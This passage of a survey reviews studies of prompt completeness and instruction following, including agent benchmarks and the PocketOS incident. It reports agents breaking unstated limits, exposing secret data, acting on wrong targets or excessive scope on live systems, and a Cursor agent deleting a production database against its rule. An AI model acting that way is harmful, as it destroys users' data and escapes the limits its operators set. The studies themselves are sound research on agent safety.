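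Models from late 2026 also gain from fuller prompts. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and other models problems such as choosing an apartment for a group. The model had to decide whether to act, ask a question, or, if no option satisfied every constraint, propose relaxing one. The problems came in matched pairs, and only one problem in each pair allowed immediate action. With the original prompts, GPT-6 Astra decided both problems correctly in 76.67 per cent of 540 pairs. When the researchers spelled out what the response had to contain, the figure rose to 98.33 per cent, even though the added text described only the form of the answer.

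A larger test in the same study shows that greater ability is little help when an arbitrary convention goes unstated. GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised all 720 cases in which a constraint had to give way, but none of its answers passed the full check. The checking program required an entry in a particular place, which the original prompt hadn't consistently specified, and every answer lacked that entry there. Some answers had put the proposed action elsewhere, where a human reader would have found it. Li and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what the prompt requested and what the program checked.

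Other gains are smaller. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that explicit requirements for the reply cut the share of unusable replies from 0.52 to 0.43 across eight models. Claude Opus 5 improved most, from 0.72 to 0.53. A notice about who would read the reply lowered the overall share only to 0.50.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) estimates how often current models satisfy requirements they haven't understood. Its 100 software tasks contain 512 requirements, some of which the client discloses only during a clarifying conversation. Nine models answered a question about each requirement and also wrote the software. Depending on the model, the code passed a requirement's tests 86.3 to 91.3 per cent of the time when the answer was right, and 33.9 to 68.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong or missing. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of understanding a requirement,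 because requirements that are hard to understand may also be hard to program.

### Examples as part of a specification

An example can exclude unwanted outputs just as a rule can. A user who shows that "remove duplicates" should turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4 rules out the reading that keeps one copy of each number. Examples can also teach a model how to do a task, which helped early language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, often did better at a new task when its prompt contained a few solved cases. Including such cases is called few-shot prompting, and a prompt without examples is called zero-shot.

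Strong models no longer gain much from worked examples in the prompt. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing eight worked examples, selected by several methods. In most settings the examples made no difference or made results worse. The paper concludes that they mainly show a strong model how to format its answer.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) found that worked examples lowered the scores of reasoning models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions. These models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Their scores fell even though the experimenters had picked examples relevant to each problem and some of the models had trained on reasoning in the same style.

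The effect of adding demonstrations varies greatly from model to model. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) compares zero-shot scores with scores under five demonstration settings. Qwen2.5-72B scored 89.1 without demonstrations and between 80.2 and 99.7 with them. The smallest Gemma 4 model scored 52.7 without them and did worse in all five settings, with scores between 28.8 and 46.1.

A competition mathematics problem is a complete specification because it has only one right answer. Examples can't make it more complete, so experiments on such problems measure only how well models learn from examples. They don't show how much an example helps when the instructions have a gap. The LiveCodeBench results suggest that examples can help a good deal in that case, since the worked samples stayed in the prompt after the constraint was removed.

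However, a few examples are rarely enough to determine a rule. Turning 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4 fits both "delete every number that appears more than once" and "delete every 2".

### People who learn to write requirements

Researchers or language models wrote the prompts in most of these experiments, but ordinary users begin with less complete ones. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied beginning programmers who used a language model to write code. The information in a student's prompt predicted success, while weak technical vocabulary was only correlated with failure. Students who got stuck tended to make trivial edits to their prompts.

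In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to supply the missing information. They analysed 30 novices who had been randomly assigned to two kinds of training. Fifteen practised stating requirements and received automated feedback on what they had left out or got wrong. The other fifteen watched a standard prompting tutorial and practised with ChatGPT. Before and after the training, everyone wrote prompts to reproduce an existing game or chat assistant from examples of its behaviour. Using a full list of each product's requirements, the researchers scored each prompt by the share of requirements it stated correctly and each output by the share of the desired features it had.

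The average of the two scores rose by 19.1 points in the requirements group, from 21.9 to 40.9 per cent, and by 0.7 points in the other group. One of those scores measures the skill the training taught directly. The score for outputs alone, which matters more to a user, rose by 12.7 points.

Across all the prompts, the quality of the requirements had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the quality of GPT-4o's output. (A value of 1 would mean that both measures put the prompts in the same order.) With o3-mini, a stronger model, the same prompts produced better outputs overall, and the correlation was 0.80. The users' requirements still mattered with the stronger model, which followed them more faithfully, so the differences between prompts showed up more clearly in the results.

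One exception to this pattern was the game Connect4, where the correlation with GPT-4o was only 0.10 because the model sometimes wrote a text version and sometimes a graphical one. The text version always displayed whose turn it was, even if the prompt didn't ask for it. In the graphical version, only one of the six people who had correctly asked for this message got it.

Output quality fell as the number of missing requirements rose (a correlation of −0.49), but it had almost no correlation with the number of inaccurate ones (0.05). Ma and colleagues infer that models can correct inaccuracies but struggle to supply missing requirements. But inaccuracies were rare, at 0.6 per participant against 4.4 omissions, so the study had little chance to detect their effect.

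An automatic prompt improver added, on average, only half a missing requirement per participant. It never added the most idiosyncratic ones, such as crossing out the winning cells in Connect4.

More recently, *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) compared different amounts of required specification. In the experiment, 72 people used ChatGPT-4o to write a short Python program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether a set of requests fit the available resources. A third of the participants started at once. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a longer template that also asked what must always hold, what must never happen, which edge cases exist and how to break ties.

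Of 33 hidden tests, the programs failed 21.54 on average without a template, 19.67 with the short template and 11.38 with the long one. In a simple comparison, the difference among the three groups is highly significant. In a more cautious statistical model, failures with the long template are also about half those without a template, but that difference is no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

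Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The tests relied partly on rules that the task description left open, such as what counts as typical working hours, so participants had to think of the same rules as the researchers. The long template reminds people to look for such rules, but they still have to guess which ones the researchers chose.

Writing the rules down also changed people's confidence in their programs. Participants without a template overestimated their program's test score by about 23 percentage points. Those with the long template underestimated theirs by about 22, even though their programs were better.

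### Where the curve flattens

These results suggest that as a prompt states more, correctness rises steeply at first and then levels off, provided that the most important information comes first. A good summary puts it first, but the short template didn't, and its users gained little until the longer template covered edge cases and forbidden behaviour.

The level at which the curve flattens depends on the task and the model. When the prompt kept 80 per cent of the paragraphs in Zi and colleagues' descriptions, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 76.7 per cent of the parallel problems and the 1.5B version solved 42.9 per cent. The gap was about half as large on HumanEval, where the 14B model solved 74.7 per cent and the 1.5B model solved 58.7 per cent.

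A fuller specification can also improve one aspect of an output without improving another. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) had models translate database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, with and without an 18-document specification. With the specification, the share of outputs that loaded without errors rose from 72.0 to 97.3 per cent. But when the results were compared with those from a live Oracle database, 19 of 42 checks passed in both conditions. The researchers also found a rule in the specification that made the translation worse when a model followed it.

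Extra information sometimes makes no visible difference to correctness. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two leading coding agents on 17 real programming tasks, varying how they received a project's context file, a document of background and instructions for agents. Correctness didn't measurably change, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The agents failed because they couldn't write the required code, and the context file never turned a near miss into a pass.

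## What agents do when goals, context, targets or limits are missing

When a model only writes text, a reader can catch a wrong guess before it does any harm. An agent may act on the same guess by deleting a file or changing a live system before anyone reads its report. How an agent responds to an incomplete specification depends largely on what information is missing. Agents tend to stop when they have no goal, but they carry on as usual when nobody has told them about a limit.

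### One job in seven versions

Huang and colleagues designed their benchmark to compare these cases. Its 48 tasks are practical computer jobs, such as setting folder permissions, transcribing a recording or summarising a website's access logs. The researchers adapted 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and 20 from Harness-Bench, which compares agent harnesses. Each task has one fully specified version and six reduced ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing.

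One task is to count the lines in a text file. In the full version, the agent gets the file's name and an instruction to return a single number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instruction is to return "a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with no goal, the agent learns only where the file is and which other data it must leave alone.

Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 per version. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, and GLM-5.3.

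Programs scored every run against the full version of the task, whichever version the agent had received. A run is complete if the agent produced the required output and took the required steps. It is compliant if no action in the agent's log broke the task's limits. A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. The table gives percentages of runs and the average number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

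| Information the agent received | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 |
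| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 |

Agents failed almost a quarter of runs even with full information, so gaps can't explain every failure in the other rows. But each kind of gap lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks. For goals, context and constraints, leaving information out did more harm than making it ambiguous.

### Missing goals

In 80.0 per cent of the runs without a goal, the agent kept within the limits but did not finish the task. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one pairing, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. It failed to take the task's final action, such as submitting a result, in 71.7 per cent of runs without a goal and 3.6 per cent of runs with full information.

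Stopping is often the right choice. An agent that knows only the location of a file can't work out that the user wants the number of lines in it. Some agents asked what to do, but nobody answered them, so a run that ended with a sensible question counted as incomplete. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers gave each run that contained a question the success rate of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. This raises the estimated success rate without a goal from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent, still less than half the rate with full information.

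The successes without a goal look like lucky guesses, because agents could seldom repeat them. Without a goal, agents succeeded at least once in three runs on 23.8 per cent of the 960 combinations of task, model and harness, but succeeded all three times on only 3.4 per cent. With full information, they succeeded at least once on 85.0 per cent and all three times on 67.0 per cent.

A missing goal also made token use less predictable. The median run used 58,400 tokens, fewer than the 74,300 for a fully specified task, because many agents stopped early. But the tenth of runs that used the most tokens each used about 289,000 or more, compared with about 195,000 for fully specified tasks, and 82.1 per cent of these long runs failed to complete the task.

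### Missing context

An agent that lacks context knows what to produce but not which sources to use. In one task, the agent must produce a sales report that follows company policy. The full version names the tool that supplies the authoritative figures and shows the format of the final submission. The ambiguous version refers only to "available task sources". The version with missing context gives no guidance on sources or on how to submit the report. The agent can also open neighbouring and archived data, which the task forbids it to treat as authoritative.

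When context was ambiguous, agents spent much of their effort searching. They used 69 per cent more tokens than with full information, and their runs were more than twice as likely to hit the five-minute time limit. GLM-5.3 in Codex used tools to retrieve irrelevant context in 75.3 per cent of these runs, up from 1.2 per cent.

An agent can fail the completion check even after taking the final action, for example by submitting a report based on the wrong data, so a low completion rate doesn't mean that the agents gave up. With ambiguous context, GLM-5.3 in Codex stayed within the limits but didn't complete the task in about 47 per cent of runs, but only about 24 per cent of runs lacked the final action. In roughly half of the unfinished runs, the agent took that action, but its output was wrong or it had skipped a required step.

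Some of those required steps may matter little to a user. In the access-log task, one agent's report passed every content check, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had never listed its tools and had called up a preview that the prescribed procedure didn't include. The reduced versions often leave out such steps, so part of the fall in completion may come from agents that did acceptable work in another way.

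### Missing limits

When the limits were missing, agents completed 77.5 per cent of the runs, half a percentage point more than with full information. None of these completed runs, about 2,230, succeeded, and each broke at least one limit that the researchers had withheld.

The design makes such breaches very likely. Each task comes with tools that the full version forbids, and in the version without limits those tools look like an ordinary part of the job. For example, one task is to find three possible times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The full version bans access to protected profiles and validation packets, and it includes descriptions of the two tools that open them, stating that the tools expose private material and aren't needed. The version without limits drops the ban, shortens one description to "Open the readiness profile for this task," and adds a suggestion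 to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful.

An agent that follows this suggestion breaks a rule it cannot know about. The zero therefore reflects both the added hint and the missing ban. The instructions for writing these versions allowed similar hints in other tasks. Few ordinary jobs combine an unstated ban, a forbidden tool with a harmless description and an invitation to use it, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents do harm.

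It does show that completed work is not evidence of a complete specification. In 77.5 per cent of runs, the agents did roughly what the user had stated, but the chance that such an output was acceptable, P(A | S) in the earlier identity, was zero.

Inspecting the finished product doesn't reveal the problem either. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 12 reports for the access-log task, six with full information and six with ambiguous limits, and all 12 files were byte-for-byte identical. But it broke the limits in five of those runs, once by opening a packet of secret security data. A reviewer could have found these violations only in the log of the agent's actions.

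Agents mostly respected the same limits when the task stated them clearly. In 33 of the tasks, the two kinds of forbidden tool were available in every version. On these tasks, GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with full information, 56 of 99 with ambiguous limits and 98 of 99 with missing limits. The full versions also described the tools more explicitly, so the stated rule may not explain the whole difference.

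An ambiguous limit is a partial safeguard, and compliance under ambiguous limits was 46.6 per cent across all tasks. In the meeting task, the ambiguous version still forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of submitting the result, so the agent has to decide whether the rule covers them.

Huang and colleagues advise users to state limits first, then the desired result, and then the inputs, because agents rarely notice a missing limit. Agents asked at least one question in 31.8 per cent of runs without a goal, but in only 4.9 per cent of runs without limits. The study didn't test whether following this order improves results, but the reasoning is still good. Agents usually leave the job unfinished when the goal is missing but finish it when a limit is missing, so users are less likely to notice that they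 forgot a limit.

### How gaps change the rankings

The models that did best with full information weren't the best at handling missing information. The table gives each model's percentage success rate with full information and its average across the six reduced versions.

| Model | Full information | Average with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9 | 24.8 |
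| GLM-5.3 | 68.9 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 19.5 |

When the goal is missing, GPT-5.6 Sol drops from first place to fourth, GPT-5.6 Luna drops from second to last, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rises from last to first. DeepSeek's low score with full information is due in large part to one harness, OpenClaw, in which it succeeded only 35.4 per cent of the time. In the other three, it scored between 68.8 and 81.3 per cent.

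When Huang and colleagues credited agents for their questions in the way described above, the models' averages stayed in the same order, so unanswered questions don't explain the new order.

The harness also affects success, and its effect depends on the model. NanoBot had the second-best average of the four harnesses when agents had full information and the worst when information was missing. With information missing, GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest average success of all 20 pairings of model and harness (30.6 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Luna in NanoBot had the lowest (4.9 per cent). Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

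Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on whether they are compared by completion rate or success rate. When the limits were ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower because more of its completed runs broke a limit.

How much a gap lowers the success rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the specification. Given the same reduced requests, one agent succeeded about six times as often as another. But every model did worse with each kind of gap than with full information.

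### Vague targets on live systems

Some wrong actions, unlike a wrong report, are hard to undo. Ji and colleagues studied this danger in 69 jobs from software operations, the work of maintaining code and the live systems that run it. The jobs include deleting stale branches, restarting a service, silencing an alert and removing old files from storage. Each is a simplified version of a real operation, based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For example, jobs that destroy data draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

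The requests vary in three respects:

- Intent has four levels, from an explicit statement of the action to a request that leaves the agent to judge whether the user wants it done now.
- The target also has four levels, from the full name of one object to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
- Blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistake would spread, has two levels: a contained setting, and a shared or production system that other people depend on.

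Every combination appeared for every job, which gave 4 × 4 × 2 × 69 = 2,208 prompts. The system the agent worked on and the correct action stayed the same throughout. The agents ran commands without asking for approval. They used real programs such as Git where possible and realistic imitations of larger systems.

A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. A safe success means the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more. Otherwise, it may have acted on a wrong target, gone beyond the necessary scope, or both. For example, deleting a colleague's branch acts on a wrong target, while a command that deletes more than necessary exceeds the scope even if it also deletes the right branch.

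The table covers only runs in which the agent acted. Each cell gives the percentage at the clearest level and then at the vaguest. For blast radius, the first percentage is for the contained setting and the second is for the shared one.

| What varies | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
| Intent | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
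| Blast radius | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

A vague target does by far the most damage. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can recover from loose wording about the action if only one object fits the request. When several objects fit, many agents picked a plausible one from what they found nearby and acted on it instead of stopping. With the vaguest targets, agents acted in 36.4 to 81.3 per cent of runs, depending on the agent.

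Naming the target is easy and helps, but even with a unique target, 31.4 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted went beyond the necessary scope. Vague intent may account for some of that, because the runs with unique targets covered all four levels of intent. Ji and colleagues give no separate result for the 69 prompts that were explicit in every respect, so it isn't known how often these agents overstep when a request has no gaps. Safe success on those prompts was probably higher than the 67.9 per cent average for unique targets, since clearer intent also helped.

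The blast radius hardly changed how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs in contained settings and 64.0 per cent on shared or production systems. This might be fine when a request is fully explicit, because the user has decided to accept the risk, but a careful person given a vague request would be slower to guess when a mistake could take down a live service. The pattern was similar for all five agents, although the two levels of blast radius are a weaker test than the four levels of target or intent.

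Some kinds of job were riskier than others, whatever the prompt said. Agents exceeded the scope in 59.8 per cent of all runs on deployment and traffic jobs, 77.2 per cent on infrastructure jobs, and between 14.4 and 37.6 per cent on the seven other kinds. Deleting one expired file affects only that file. Changing how traffic reaches a service often means editing settings that other services share, so a prompt that would be harmless for deleting the file can be dangerous here.

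### How often the agents overstepped

The abstract of Ji and colleagues' paper puts the share of runs that violate at least one boundary at 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, depending on the agent. The introduction applies the same range only to runs in which the agent acted. The results for individual agents show that the introduction is right. OpenAI's Codex agent with the model Codex-5.1-mini, for example, had a safe success in 15.5 per cent of all its runs and overstepped in 32.6 per cent. It therefore acted in 48.1 per cent of runs, and

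32.6 / 48.1 = 67.8 per cent

of those were violations. As a share of all runs, the violation rate was between 27.0 and 46.3 per cent.

Over all runs, DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness had the highest rates of both safe success (36.8 per cent) and boundary violations (46.3 per cent). Both rates were high because it acted in 83.0 per cent of runs, while most of the other agents acted in about half. When it acted, it was about as likely to violate a boundary as three of the other four agents. A test that counted only correct actions would have ranked it first, even though it violated a boundary more often than it succeeded.

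These percentages don't predict how often real companies will have accidents. The jobs ran in simplified systems where no one approved commands, and real operators often know facts that would show which object a request refers to. The scoring accepted only one action per job, so it may have rejected defensible alternatives. The models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, and stronger models may guess better. But even a stronger model can't identify the right object among several equally plausible ones if nothing in the system distinguishes them.

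### The PocketOS deletion

Ji and colleagues illustrate the danger with a real case. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS and the backups stored with it. PocketOS is a small company that provides software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the data was on the servers of the hosting company Railway.

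The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes. It ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command, and the deletion took nine seconds.

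The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. The latest backup the company could restore was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane doesn't quote the request, but according to his account, the agent was working in staging and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its standing instructions also included a rule against destructive commands "unless the user explicitly requests them".

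The agent lacked at least two facts. First, it didn't know that the volume held production data, and its instructions apparently didn't include this. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not a reliable record of what caused it. Second, it didn't know the token's full permissions. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't realise that it could also delete volumes, so he couldn't have warned the agent.

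Ji and colleagues attribute the accident to an instruction that didn't enforce its intended scope, but that only partly explains it. Missing facts made the deletion far more harmful than the agent may have expected, but the agent also went against the evident purpose of a rule it had been given when it deleted a volume without permission. As the agent quoted it, the rule covers "destructive/irreversible git commands". Most people would take that to include wiping a database, but read literally, the rule doesn't cover the deletion, which was a command to Railway.

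In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database but disputes Crane's claim that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says the company did offer tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route led to a token with more access than the job needed.

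Railway later recovered all the data. The command the agent had used erased volumes immediately, although deletions from Railway's own dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since made deletions through that command reversible for 48 hours too, so users can undo them within that time however they worded their request to the agent.

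## How often models follow everything they are told

A model can fail to follow a request even when the request has no gaps. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents with full information succeeded in only 76.5 per cent of runs. The second premise of the argument for unchecked outputs is that the output satisfies the specification, so P(S) is 1. How close a model comes to this depends on how many requirements the prompt states and what kind they are.

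### Nineteen requirements at once

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of a task's 20 requirements. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7 per cent of the time. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama.

Just over a third of the requirements accounted for the significant drops, some of which were very large. GPT-4o used analogies and examples 81.3 per cent less often, and Llama mentioned transport options 63.9 per cent less often. Neither requirement obviously conflicts with the others.

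These averages describe single requirements, but a user needs the whole output to be right. If the model met or missed each requirement independently, the chance of meeting all 19 would be the single rate raised to the power 19:

0.987^19 ≈ 0.78

0.85^19 ≈ 0.046

0.797^19 ≈ 0.013

If each requirement were met as often as when it is stated alone, 22 outputs in 100 would miss at least one. If each were met at GPT-4o's average rate for the long prompt, fewer than one output in 20 would meet them all. In either case, the share of outputs meeting every requirement would be lower if some requirements were harder than others, because the product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are equal.

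If failures are not assumed to be independent, an average of 0.85 is consistent with any value of P(S) from 0 to 0.85. P(S) is 0.85 if all the failures fall in the same 15 per cent of outputs and the rest are flawless. It is 0 if the failures are spread evenly, so that every output misses two or three of the 19 requirements (the average is 19 × 0.15 = 2.85).

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured whether failures on different constraints tend to occur together. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, such as exactly three paragraphs or no word longer than eight letters, and programs checked every constraint. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation between failures was 0.067, close to independence. The highest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text.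 For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint on sentence count.

Even so, multiplying a broad average can give too low an estimate. When given eight constraints, the 15 models met each one 40.7 per cent of the time on average. Raising that figure to the power eight gives less than 0.1 per cent, yet 5.7 per cent of the texts met all eight. The average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones, and strong models given easy lists probably wrote most of the texts that met all eight. Yang and colleagues' averages also cover several tasks and many prompts, so GPT-4o's actual share of flawless outputs may well have been higher than 5 per cent.

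### Longer lists and newer models

The best-known test of long instruction lists is IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* The model must write a business report that includes up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included only 68 per cent of them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily from the start.

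Newer models can handle far longer lists of this kind. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The new models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, but at 5,000 that still leaves out about 50 words, so such a report doesn't satisfy its specification.

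Including a given word is easy, because the model only has to write it once. GPT-5.5 was also the best model in Vasileva's test, but once there were seven constraints, fewer than half of its texts met them all. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Compliance with constraints on structure, such as the number of sentences, fell twice as fast as compliance with constraints on words. Many of the constraints with the fastest declines require the model to keep track of something throughout the text.

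Some of these requirements are hard to meet even alone. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, given a single instruction, avoided commas every time but wrote the right number of sentences only 73 per cent of the time. The study also shows how much the result can depend on the checker. According to Kutomanov, a language model judge passed 65.7 per cent of the answers to prompts with ten instructions, while programs passed 21.3 per cent.

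In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, some easy and some hard. Five of the rules were always the same: a word limit, a set number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the percentage of essays that met every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
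|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

At 120 and 160 rules, no essay met them all.

This decline is too steep for the number of rules alone to explain, so each rule must have become harder to meet as the list grew. If 40 rules were no harder than four separate sets of ten, Claude Sonnet 5 would satisfy all of them 0.938^4 = 77 per cent of the time, but it did so only 23.8 per cent of the time. The real gap is probably larger, since the 30 extra rules concern only words and are easier than the five fixed ones. The rules may have become harder because dozens of compulsory words are difficult to fit into an essay with a word limit, whereas an IFScale report can grow with its list.

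Compliance now starts to decline at thousands of items rather than hundreds when models only have to include each item, but it still started to decline within the first ten or twenty requirements when those were mixed or structural. All three 2026 tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so the exact limits are probably out of date.

### Requirements that collide

No model, however capable, can satisfy a contradictory specification. Contradictions become more likely as a list of requirements grows, because n requirements form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and one incompatible pair makes the whole specification contradictory. A list of 19 requirements contains 171 pairs.

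Vasileva's method gives an idea of how quickly conflicts can become common as constraints are added. A program drew constraints at random from a pool of 36 and rejected any set that no text could satisfy. It rejected about 32 per cent of the sets of four and about 98 per cent of the sets of twelve. These constraints are unusually strict, so requirements for a real product should clash less often. Vasileva also deliberately gave the models some impossible sets. When told to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone", the models consistently broke the ban on the letter.

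Most conflicts are milder. In Yang and colleagues' study, making a product description easy to skim competed with other rules about its format. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) studied prompts with up to ten instructions and concluded that tension between instructions is an important cause of the decline. They built a tool that scores the conflict in a prompt, so that a developer can see how much a new instruction is likely to reduce compliance.

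However, the decline persists even when conflicting constraints are removed. Vasileva excluded sets of constraints that couldn't all be met and found almost no sign that particular pairs interfered with each other, but success still fell sharply. Yang and colleagues also found many large drops without an obvious conflict.

Repairing the output afterwards helps a little. Elder and colleagues' method for doing this raised the rate of following instructions by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 points with ten. In Vasileva's experiments, telling the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Having it revise its own text, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of constraints it could handle by only one or two, and taking the best of five requires somebody to check all five.

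### Stating less on purpose

If models lose track of long lists but meet many requirements without being told, a prompt might work better with some of its requirements removed. Yang and colleagues built an optimiser to test this. It tries up to nine combinations of requirements and scores the outputs against the full list, including the requirements left out of the prompt. They applied it to the prompts with 19 requirements, using Llama 3.3 70B.

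The optimiser removed about half of the requirements, including 77.0 per cent of those about format, which models often meet by default. Prompts became nearly half as long, and average accuracy rose by 3.8 points. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where accuracy rose from 83.5 to 92.2 per cent. For travel advice, it rose only from 80.3 to 81.0 per cent. A second optimiser, which reorganised the requirements and merged related ones, raised average accuracy by 5.8 points, so a prompt can also improve without losing half its content.

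The first two premises conflict in these results. Removing a requirement makes a specification less complete, yet here the outputs met more of the requirements overall. The shorter prompt relies on one model's default behaviour, which an update can change. The optimiser found its prompts by scoring outputs on sample inputs, and a writer could not have told which requirements to drop from reading the prompt alone.

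### Standing instructions for coding agents

Context files such as AGENTS.md hold instructions that programmers write for coding agents to follow on every task in a project. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. Four coding agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from less popular projects whose developers had written their own context files. With files generated by a language model, the agents solved 0.5 per cent fewer tasks on the first set and 2 per cent fewer on the second than without a file. With the developers' own files, they solved 2.4 per cent more. None of these differences was statistically significant. Cost rose by 20 to 23 per cent with generated files and by up to 19 per cent with the developers' files.

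The agents generally followed the instructions in the files. For example, they used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Descriptions of how the project was organised didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

Two features of the study may make context files look less useful than they are. It measured success by whether the code passed tests, but a project's conventions can matter to its developers even if no test checks them. Gloaguen and colleagues also rewrote the 138 new tasks as detailed descriptions with precise specifications, which left less for a context file to add. They recommend that developers include in context files only what an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project.

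*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* reports that one way of supplying a context file reduced wasted runs of the full test suite, so extra context doesn't always raise costs.

Instructions for agents can be much longer than the lists in most laboratory tests. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. According to Kutomanov's survey, even the best model followed fewer than 30 per cent of the instructions completely. Models had particular trouble with tool descriptions and complex constraint structures.

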